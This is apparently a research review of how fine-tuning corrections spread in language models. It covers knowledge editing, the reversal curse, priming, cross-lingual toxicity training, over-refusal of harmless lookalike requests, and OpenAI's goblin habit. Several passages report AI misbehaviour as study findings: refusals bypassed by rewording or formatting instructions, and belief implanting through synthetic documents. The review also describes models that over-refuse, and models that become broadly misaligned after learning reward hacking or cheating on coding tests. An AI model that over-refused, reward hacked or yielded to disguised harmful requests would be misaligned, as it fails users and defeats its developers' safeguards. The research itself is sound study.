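All these methods start from a fault that somebody has already noticed. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels instead use activations on the preference data to predict how DPO will change a model's values before any training. Their predictions for Olmo 3 had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. Their method still requires a list of values to check. Ai2, the institute that makes the Olmo models, describes an analysis of preference data that needed no such list. The analysis revealed both the greater willingness to comply with harmful requests and a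 change that a prepared list would probably have missed: training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish.

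## Corrections of fact

Correcting a model on the Earth's mass should change its answer about the Earth's density but not its answer about the mass of Mars, even though the Mars question is worded much more like the corrected one. Corrections of fact are therefore useful for testing whether a correction spreads to logically related questions or to similar-looking ones. Most of the evidence suggests that it spreads to similar-looking ones, though much of that evidence comes from small, old models.

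### What should follow from a new fact

The stated goal of model editing is often logical consistency, meaning that when one fact changes, everything it implies should change too. Hase and colleagues point out that this makes editing a case of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without settling on a method. Under the classical theory, from 1985, a reasoner who meets a contradiction should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and information, but there is no accepted rule for identifying them.

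A model might give the Earth's mass as 6 × 10²² kg, its radius as 6,400 km and its surface gravity as 9.8 metres per second squared. These can't all be right, because that mass and radius give a gravity of about 0.1. Correcting the mass removes the contradiction, and nothing else needs to change. But if a model that had all three figures right is trained to give the wrong mass, its figure for gravity could fall to 0.1, its figure for the radius could shrink to 640 km, or it could abandon Newton's law. The model would have to make one of these changes to stay consistent, but logic doesn't determine which.

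Some facts have more consequences than anyone can list. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the Moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Working out consequences also takes computation, so a sensible reasoner stops at some point. A language model may not have a single set of beliefs to keep consistent. It learned from many authors who disagree, so an edit might change what it writes in the manner of one author but not the others. If it is more like a database, the people who maintain it are responsible for any contradictions.

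These objections are strong against expecting a model to update everything a correction implies, but weak against expecting a model corrected on the Earth's mass to update its answer about the Earth's density, which is that mass divided by an undisputed volume. It seems fair to expect a model to update the nearest consequences of a correction, but not to mark it down for missing remote ones.

Hase and colleagues also complain that nearly all tests of editing turn a true answer into a false one, because it is easier to find facts that a model gets right than facts it gets wrong. They cite earlier evidence that implanting a falsehood is easier than fixing an error. But corrections could carry over to entailed questions more easily than falsehoods do. For example, a true mass for the Earth agrees with the rest of the model's training data on gravity and density, while a false one conflicts with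 it. The scores below may therefore understate how well real corrections carry over.

To measure the shortfall exactly, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right conclusion. They generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts. In this world, for example, where people studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on the text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, which gave the probability each answer should have after an edit. Then they edited one fact at a time in the language model, using a restricted form of fine-tuning.

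The edits always succeeded. When an edit should also have changed the answer to a second question about the same person, the model gave the new answer 1 percent of the time. Accuracy on questions about other people changed by at most one point. Most likely, the model kept its old answers to the second questions, as if training had changed one line of a table. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better, since theirs never learned what words like "not" and "or" mean.

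### Six kinds of test

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, the best-known test on real language models. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built it from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The abstract gives 5,000 edits, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. The recent facts are real, but for the others the researchers swapped in a false answer of the right type, such as London for the capital of France. They wrote logical rules by hand for 54 relations and used these rules to generate 19 to 27 questions per edit, all within two steps of the edited fact.

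The questions fall into six kinds, shown here for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| Kind of test | Example | The answer should |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | Change |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Change |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Change |
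| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Change |
| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Stay |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stay |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods. ROME makes a small change to the weights of one feed-forward layer, a part of the network that processes each token separately and seems to store facts. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. MEND trains a second network that reshapes the gradient so that its effect stays local. None of these is ordinary SFT, so the results apply to SFT only indirectly.

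They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose supporting facts the model had got right beforehand, so a model couldn't fail merely because it lacked information about Paisley Park Records. These are the average scores for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Accuracy (%) | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
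| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Results were consistently good only on subject aliasing, the test closest to a paraphrase, where every combination of model and method scored at least 86.8 percent.

The relation specificity scores are the most alarming, because the model had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit. After an edit to one fact about a subject, it got roughly three in five of the other questions about that subject wrong. SERAC did about as badly on unrelated questions about the same subject, even though it stores its corrections outside the weights.

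Popular subjects made logical generalisation harder. When ROME was used on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, accuracy was 53.8 percent for random subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

Larger models did better with ROME, but Cohen and colleagues got the best results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion). With GPT-3 it averaged between 78 and 90 percent, depending on the set of facts. Logical generalisation was still the weakest area, at 31 percent for popular subjects. In a sample of 100, GPT-3 declined to answer those questions 49 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for LLaMA.

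Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures for each combination of model and editing method. For LLaMA edited with ROME, only 20.5 percent of the failures repeated the old answer. Evasions such as "unknown" made up 45 percent, and other wrong or irrelevant answers made up 34.5 percent. So a model that has been corrected on the Earth's mass may well answer a question about the Earth's density with neither the old 55 kg per cubic metre nor the correct 5,500.

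Scores on RippleEdits are hard to compare across methods, because each method is tested only on questions related to the edits it made successfully. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) started from 100 edits and found that between 18 and 99 of them succeeded, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds only on the easy edits might therefore get a misleadingly high score on the related questions.

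### Similar gradients, right and wrong answers

If shared gradients carry a correction from one answer to another, they should predict which implied facts update. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this on RippleEdits with ROME and MEMIT, using GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They reduced the gradient similarity of two facts to one number,

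GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

where qₓ and aₓ are the edited question and its old answer, and q_y and a_y are the related question and its old answer. The value is 1 if the same weight changes affect both answers in the same proportions, and 0 if the two gradients are at right angles.

Related facts updated better when this number was higher, with a correlation of up to 0.85. Some of that correlation may arise because the data fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are the successful and failed edits. They make no claim about cause. For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation between similarity and change. We would expect one from the one-step formula, but ROME and MEMIT don't take plain gradient steps, which might explain why there wasn't one.

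The failures are more informative than the correlation. Suppose an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still answered "Syria". The gradients for the sentence and its negation were very similar.
- Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, they often answered "Syria" again. The gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic", the answer that ought to follow.
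- After an edit in one language, the bilingual model Baichuan did badly on the same question in the other. Here the similarity was close to zero.

The paper's abstract attributes all three to low similarity, but its measurements show that this is right only for the third. In the first two, the wrong answer had the high similarity. When similarity is high, a correction will spread whether or not it should. For example, correcting a model on the Earth's mass in kilograms could lead it to answer 6 × 10²⁴ when asked about the Earth's density.

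Model size may partly explain why corrections fail to carry over from one language to another. In the influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues, English training texts affected responses to Korean and Turkish prompts much more in larger models than in smaller ones.

Later work has also found that closeness between facts inside the model can help or harm an edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares five editing methods and measures how close the edited fact is to related facts inside the model. Edits tended to spread better to facts that should change when those facts were moderately close to the edited one, but very strong closeness could make the spread worse when their new answers differed from the edit's. Closeness to facts that should stay the same was associated with more damage to them. These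 findings are also correlational. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) treats such correlations between facts inside the model as the main source of all ripple effects, and the logical ripple effects as a by-product.

### Have newer methods closed the gap?

In a comparison from August 2026, putting the fact in the prompt still worked best. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* tested several methods on RippleEdits, using the same subjects for each and checking that every edit had succeeded. With Qwen2.5-7B, a system that looks up stored facts and adds them to the prompt scored 0.438. INLAY, the external table of corrections, scored 0.287. Three methods that edit weights or add trainable parts scored lowest: AlphaEdit with 0.168, ROME with 0.145 and WISE with 0.142. AlphaEdit is newer than ROME and restricts each update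 to directions that shouldn't disturb unrelated knowledge, but it isn't much better at updating related knowledge. The scores are lower than those from 2023, but the two protocols differ too much to conclude that performance has declined.

One reason for the gap may be that editing methods change the part of the model that stores a fact but not how the model uses it. To answer "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?", a model has to retrieve the sibling's name and then use it to retrieve the profession. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) introduces MCircKE, a method that finds the connections in the model involved in an answer and trains only those. An experiment on GPT-2 Large compared it with other choices of what to train, using 1,000 edits from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions.

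| What training could change | Edited fact (%) | Questions with several steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers only | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Everything | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| A random selection of connections | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| The connections found by MCircKE | 73.2 | 67.7 |

The first two rows differ little on the edited fact but a lot on what follows from it, as we'd expect if the feed-forward layers store the fact and other parts of the model use it to answer related questions. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and has under a billion weights, so the size of the advantage may be different in current models.

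Other methods do the reasoning outside the weights. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to derive the facts that an edit implies, so that they can be added to the model too. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) puts the new fact in the prompt together with worked reasoning steps. It also notes that edited models generally do worse the more steps a question requires. A chatbot that reasons before it answers might avoid some of these errors without either method. For example, it could write down the new mass and divide by the volume to get the density, provided that it starts from the mass.

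### Facts that work in one direction

Some failures involve no chain of reasoning. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they had GPT-4 make up celebrities and descriptions, paired them at random, and fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

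The celebrities had to be fictional because the models might have seen reversed sentences about real ones in pretraining. The result therefore implies less about well-known facts such as the Earth's mass. A model asked which planet has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kg has probably seen the fact stated in that order many times, regardless of the correction. The reversal curse should most affect corrections that supply new information.

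The severity of the reversal curse depends on the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, and 0 percent for Llama, which was trained to predict the next token. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, and this also greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Networks can therefore learn the missing inference, but ordinary training on a sentence in one direction doesn't teach it.

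### Implanting a belief with documents

A developer who wants a corrected fact to affect a model's answers to related questions can train the model on many documents that take the fact for granted. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes these documents in forms such as news articles, textbook passages and scripts. For a fact about the Earth, they might include an exam question on escape velocity or a magazine piece on how Henry Cavendish weighed the planet, so many of the fact's consequences appear explicitly in the training data.

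*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests which features make such documents work. The experimenters started with poor documents, which had contradictions, vague statements and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with each other and state the fact directly helped a lot, while making them realistic helped much less. It also made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none, so the missing source that worried Hase and colleagues mattered little in these experiments.

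Models are also harder to argue out of beliefs learned from training documents than beliefs given in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares two approaches. One trains a separate model on 10,000 documents for each of 25 facts. The other trains a model on documents whose facts also appear in its prompt, to teach it to believe new facts placed there. The second approach worked better than prompting the original model, but users could talk the model out of the belief over several turns more easily than with the first approach. A model may therefore draw more of the consequences of a fact in its prompt than of one in its weights, yet give up the fact more easily.

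A belief that a model states when asked directly may not guide what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The documents were supposed to prevent models that later learned to reward hack from becoming broadly misaligned. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned when further training taught them to do it. An instruction to the same effect in the training prompts did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably steer later learning when they add a new association, but do not easily override an old one. If the same holds for planets, teaching a model a planet's mass for the first time would be easier than replacing a mass it has already connected with other things.

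### Answers that ignore the subject

Corrections can fail to carry over to related questions, but SFT on facts can also push a model towards one answer for a whole class of questions. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) traced this to attention, the operation that determines how much each token of the prompt contributes to the answer.

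They analysed a network with one layer and a prompt of two tokens, the subject and the type of question. Each token adds something to the score of every possible answer. What the subject adds to the score of the right answer is the fact's salience, and it grows as the model meets the fact more often in pretraining. When the model trains on the fact again, attention shifts towards the subject in proportion to

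s_rel − p_rel,

where s_rel measures how much the subject's contribution favours the right answer over the model's current prediction, and p_rel measures the same for the question type.

Suppose "Earth" adds 0.2 to the score of the exponent 24, "mass" adds 1, and neither adds anything to 22. With equal attention to both tokens, 24 has a score of 0.6 and a probability of 0.65. Then s_rel is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 and p_rel is 1 × 0.35 = 0.35. The difference is negative, so attention moves from "Earth" to "mass". The question about Mars also contains "mass", so the model now attends less to the subject there too. The more attention shifts, the more likely the model is to give the Earth's exponent for Mars. If "Earth" had contributed more than "mass", the same step would have made the model attend more to every planet's name.

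Ghosal and colleagues checked this on Llama-7B with two training sets of true facts, one about well-known subjects and the other about obscure ones. Both sets used the same three relations and the same three answers (the USA, soccer and actor). The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had learned to reply "actor" regardless of the name would get them wrong. Accuracy was 44.5 percent after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4 percent after training on the obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject's name. Before either training, the model scored 20.1 percent, so the obscure facts also improved accuracy, presumably by teaching the model the format.

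On history questions from a standard exam benchmark, Llama-7B scored 61.4 percent after training on the half of the facts it knew best, 55.6 percent after training on the other half, and 58.8 percent after training on all of them. In a similar comparison on short-answer questions, training on a random half worked nearly as well as training on the best-known half, which suggests that including some familiar facts offsets most of the harm from training on less familiar ones.

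The facts a model gets wrong are mostly ones it stores weakly, so a training set made up only of corrections comes close to the worst case. An earlier paper with nearly the same title, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023), describes a related effect called frequency shock, in which fine-tuned models gave rare answers too often if they were in the training set and common answers too seldom if they were not.

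### Vermilion water

A single new text can have a similar effect. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught models one odd passage at a time, mixed in with ordinary training. One passage about hurricanes ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model gave vermilion as a colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. Its answer about polluted water described the colour as often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion".

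They call this priming, and define it as the probability of the new word after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. They measured it for 1,320 passages built around 12 words: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Vermilion spread much less to questions about countries or jobs than to questions about other colours. Because the measure is a ratio, a word that goes from one chance in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but would still almost never appear. But the models did produce the primed words more often when they wrote freely.

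The best predictor of priming was the word's probability in its passage before training. PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama all showed very little priming unless that probability was below about one in a thousand. Three presentations of a passage, spaced twenty training steps apart, were enough for the pattern to appear. When Sun and colleagues put the passage in the prompt instead of training on it, the link between low probability and priming was much weaker.

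In the Earth example, the model already gave the exponent 24 a probability of 30 percent, so by this rule the correction should prime other answers very little. Correcting the model on a planet would be more likely to affect other answers if it had given the right exponent a probability of one in ten thousand. However, the rule is based on colours and foods and might not hold for digits.

The one-step formula doesn't explain the threshold. The gap between prediction and target is 0.99 for a word with a probability of one in a hundred and 0.9999 for one in ten thousand, so the first step is almost the same size for both. Training does have to raise the probability of a less likely word by a larger factor before the model learns it. That would explain the pattern if priming grew along with memorisation, but it did so in PaLM-2 and not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet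 understand the mechanism.

The researchers do have evidence that surprise is a cause of priming. For the 48 passages that primed most, they wrote longer versions that led up to the odd word through intermediate ideas, to make it less surprising. The models still learned the passages, and priming fell by a median of 75 percent in PaLM-2 and 50 percent in the other two models. Spelling out the logical consequences of a passage reduced priming less. The researchers found a second remedy by accident. Discarding the largest 8 percent of the weight changes cut priming in PaLM-2 by a median of 96 percent and left the memory of the passage largely intact. Nobody knows why priming depends so heavily on the largest changes.

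### Edits that stay put

In contrast to these results, *Circuit-Diff* found that a single MEMIT edit to Gemma-2-2B preserved more than the model's average loss. The paper compared the edited model with a simplified copy of the model's internal computation, made before the edit. The copy fitted the edited model much worse on the edited fact and its paraphrases, and about as well as before on neighbouring facts, which have a different subject but the same relation and the same old answer. The edit seems to have changed the computation for the edited fact, as intended, and hardly changed it for neighbouring facts.

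An edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome changed more than a word. The internal features that became active on that prompt included ones for Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes, while features for the French Revolution and French ports dropped out. The model could draw on the newly active features to answer entailed questions, but the paper tested paraphrases and neighbouring facts, not entailed questions.

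Thousands of edits can damage a model even when a single edit does not. *SCAN* (2026) reports that general accuracy fell towards zero after 2,000 edits with MEMIT or RECT, another method that changes the model's weights.

The studies also seem to conflict on whether correcting a fact about the Earth changes answers about Mars. In *Circuit-Diff* and in the artificial world of Hase and colleagues, one edit did not affect other subjects. In RippleEdits, edits damaged answers about other facts on the same subject. Ghosal and Sun and their colleagues found damage in answers to the same kind of question about other subjects. The difference may lie in which weights the training can change. ROME and MEMIT edit the feed-forward layers at the subject's name, so the edit would affect other questions containing that name. The fine-tuning that Hase and colleagues used also changed only feed-forward layers.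 Ordinary SFT can change attention as well, and therefore how the model processes the rest of the question. This is a guess, and testing it would require training the same facts in by both methods. If it is right, a developer who corrects the Earth's mass with ROME should first check answers about the length of the Earth's year, and one who uses SFT should first check answers about Mars.

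## Corrections of style and refusal

A correction of tone, length or caution is usually meant to affect answers on every subject, unlike a correction to the mass of the Earth. In 2022, OpenAI used human comparisons of answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions in general, and most chatbots since have gone through similar training. Raters can judge answers to thousands of prompts, but users will send many millions of others, so this training would be nearly useless if its effects didn't spill over to prompts the raters never saw.

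The same spillover can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, or talk about goblins.

### From English to other languages

Training a model in one language and testing it in others is a clear way to measure useful spillover. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They then sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages, using prompts that tend to produce toxic text. mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8 percent of the prompts before the training and 3.9 percent afterwards. The figure fell by more than half in all six models they tested.

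Their explanation is that some neurons in the feed-forward layers respond to toxic prompts in several languages and, when active, make toxic words in several languages more probable. Training on English made these neurons less active, which affected the other languages too. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The effect was stronger in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English translations, as we would expect from gradient similarity.

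The training appeared to make the continuations less fluent, judging by the probabilities another model assigned to them, and in several of the trained models the continuations also became less varied.

More recently, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, studied the general quality of answers. They had EuroLLM-9B write 64 answers to each prompt in seven European languages, and scored the answers with a reward model built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English comparisons. They then used DPO to train on pairs of the best answer and a much worse one. The reward model's scores didn't need to be comparable between languages, because DPO uses only the order of the two answers in a pair.

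They also tested the model in three languages that they had left out of the training.

| Change in average test score (points) | Norwegian | Portuguese | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own answers | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| SFT on translated answers | −5.7 | −8.2 | −5.2 |

The gains are tiny, and each of these languages is closely related to one of the seven used in training, as Norwegian is to Danish. The contrast with SFT is more impressive. In the seven trained languages, a judge model rated the new model's free-form answers above the original's 54 to 58 percent of the time, and the margins were smaller with a second judge.

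*CAPO* (2025) warns that the usual methods for transferring preferences from English to another language often carry over linguistic quirks and biases that speakers of that language may not share. For instance, a tone that a rater considers suitably friendly in English could be too familiar in Korean.

### Refusals that don't reach far enough

Training a model to refuse malicious requests carries over less well between languages. Li and colleagues contrast their result with several earlier studies in which refusals learned mostly in English gave limited protection in other languages, even Chinese, which has plenty of training text.

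Rewording a request can also get past a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The model then complied with only 2 percent of the plainly worded harmful requests in one benchmark, but with 19 percent in WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are disguised. The requests in the two benchmarks also differ in content, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. Goodfire's experiment with OLMo 2 is better evidence, because adding a formatting instruction made the model comply with requests it otherwise refused.

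### Refusing harmless requests

The opposite fault is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reproduces it with a standard safety-training recipe that mixes 20,000 ordinary examples with 1,000 toxic requests and their refusals. After SFT on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B gave safe replies to more than 90 percent of harmful requests. But their refusal rate for harmless lookalikes, such as "How to kill a python process" (which is about stopping a computer program), rose above 20 percent.

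The paper also tracks how likely a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is to refuse requests during this training. One request asked about "terminating" disliked people, another asked how to eliminate jobs at a company, and a third asked what happens when a hurricane forms. Refusal became more likely for all three. Even for ordinary requests like the one about hurricanes, the probability reached about 10 percent before falling. Users would seldom see such refusals, but a small change in wording might produce one.

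To explain this, the paper measures gradient similarity between 25 toxic requests, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests. It uses only the first token of the answer, which largely settles whether a refusal follows, and divides each value by the similarity of a prompt to itself. The average similarity between toxic requests and lookalikes was high at the start of training and stayed high to the end. SFT on refusals therefore kept pushing both kinds of request in the same direction, and did nothing to pull them apart. (The measure ignores signs, so the evidence for the direction comes from the refusal rates.)

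The proposed fix is an extra stage before safety training. It takes 500 toxic requests and 250 lookalikes and trains the model to represent the two groups differently at a middle layer. The loss draws prompts from the same group together and pushes prompts from different groups apart, most strongly where the model confuses them most. The layers after the middle one stay fixed. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper then proves that

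‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + Δ,

where ‖K(x′, x)‖ is the size of the gradient similarity, h(x) the representation of prompt x at the middle layer, Q a matrix that weights its entries, c a constant and Δ a small error. Reducing the overlap between the representations of a toxic request and a lookalike therefore lowers the ceiling on their gradient similarity. Measured after this stage, the similarity had indeed dropped substantially, while the similarities between other kinds of prompt had changed little.

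The model then goes through ordinary safety training. The table compares the result with safety training alone and with a simpler remedy, which adds lookalikes with helpful answers to the SFT data. The harmless requests are the 1,319 lookalikes in the OR-Bench benchmark.

| Percent | Safety training alone | Lookalikes added to the data | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: harmless requests answered | 72 | 69 | 83 |
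| Qwen2.5-1.5B: safe replies to harmful requests | 72 | 77 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests answered | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: safe replies to harmful requests | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B: harmless requests answered | 59 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B: safe replies to harmful requests | 93 | 91 | 91 |

These are large improvements with very little loss of safety. The paper also reports near-perfect scores on another benchmark, XSTest, but the contrastive stage had trained on that benchmark's 250 lookalikes. The method also lowered Llama-3-8B's scores by five or six points on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and a judge model preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46 percent of the time.

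### The stock apology

Models over-refuse partly because of how people write the refusals used to train them. Most refusals in safety datasets open with a stock sentence, typically an apology and a statement that the model can't help, and then give reasons. Kim and Kim rewrote the same 256 refusals in several ways and trained a separate model on each version. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, tested on harmless requests from XSTest and harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.

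| Refusals in the training data | Harmless lookalikes answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39 | 2 |
| Stock sentence only | 48 | 2 |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80 | 5 |

After training on the usual kind of refusal, the model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. A version trained only on reasons explained how to blow up the balloon but still warned against blowing up a house. The other three models in the study showed the same pattern.

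Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusal sentences make a model rely on superficial cues, such as the words "blow up". This may be because the stock sentence is nearly the same in every refusal, so the gradient from each training example raises the probability of the same few tokens, whatever the request was about. By contrast, an explanation of why counterfeiting money is illegal doesn't fit a question about blowing up a balloon.

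This model failed to answer 61 percent of lookalikes, much worse than the 21 percent for the similar Llama model in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* on the same benchmark. Refusals made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's training data, compared with a twentieth of the other paper's. Kim and Kim also counted half-hearted, overcautious answers as refusals, whereas *Discern Truth from Falsehood* identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases.

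### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models picked up an unwanted habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. This didn't seem especially alarming, but the creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked into where they were appearing.

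ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which added an instruction to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy responses accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The playful instruction explained only part of this, since mentions seemed to grow with each new model. OpenAI suspected that training was a cause and compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

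That reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was in the prompt, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion during training with and without the instruction. This would be expected of a rare word if the two kinds of prompt have very similar gradients, because the same rise in log-probability multiplies the word's probability by the same factor in both cases. That factor adds far fewer mentions where the word starts out far rarer, so equal proportional growth is compatible with Nerdy responses still containing most of the goblins.

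The habit could also spread because developers often reuse a model's answers as SFT data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Training on these answers makes the model more likely to mention the creatures in every context, and some of its new answers can end up in the next dataset.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

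### A controlled test with goblins

OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the faulty reward, so its account rests on correlations and timing. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in a controlled experiment on two small models. They used SFT to make a model put the word "goblin" in its answers under one system prompt (an instruction at the start of a conversation), then measured how often it did so under other system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of its answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under the others. With some more distinctive training prompts, the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

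Zhao and colleagues think the outcome depends on how close the training prompt brings the model to its default character, the one it shows with no system prompt. To measure this, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged its internal activations, and compared the result with the average for no prompt. They repeated the experiment with 15 training prompts and three other habits, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tests. The habit spread less when the prompt took the model further from its default, with a mean correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama.

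They also changed the distance from the default character directly. First they trained a model to respond to web texts under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, which nearly eliminated the distance. Then they taught it the habits under that prompt. For agreeing with users' wrong solutions, the gap between the rate under the training prompt and the rate under other prompts shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 points, so the habit was almost as common under other prompts. For goblins, the gap only shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 points. Distance from the default character therefore seems to be a cause of containment, but it can't be the only one.

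The order of training mattered more for goblins. When the model had already learned to mention them with no system prompt, the gap after training under another prompt was 4.8 points instead of 63.5. This makes the reuse of ChatGPT's answers look like the more serious mistake, because general SFT data changes the default character directly, while a reward tied to one personality can leave it mostly unchanged.

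### Patterns that nobody put there on purpose

Developers assemble the data for later training from many separate datasets, each with its own purpose and accidental patterns. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of these patterns in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, with 85 percent of those uses in a single coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unwanted code. Only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts teach the model that Ai2 created it, but these were enough to make it credit Ai2 with other companies' models too. Several training examples contain refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the finished model refuses many kinds of harmless questions about that phone.

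Murray and colleagues also tested one such pattern by changing the training data. About 250 of Tülu 3's examples correct a false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the trained model wrongly replied that he did not invent it. The researchers trained new models with different numbers of these corrections and of added examples with true premises. Using fewer corrections or adding more true premises made the false denials rarer, and the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false premises.

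The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also reduced the false denials. So how far a correction spreads can depend on the other training data, even if no single dataset looks wrong.

A developer could easily make this mistake with planets. Suppose users keep giving wrong masses for them, and the developer trains the model on answers that contradict the users. If every figure in the training prompts is wrong, the model can achieve a low loss by learning to contradict any figure a user offers, including the correct figure of 6 × 10²⁴ kg for the Earth.

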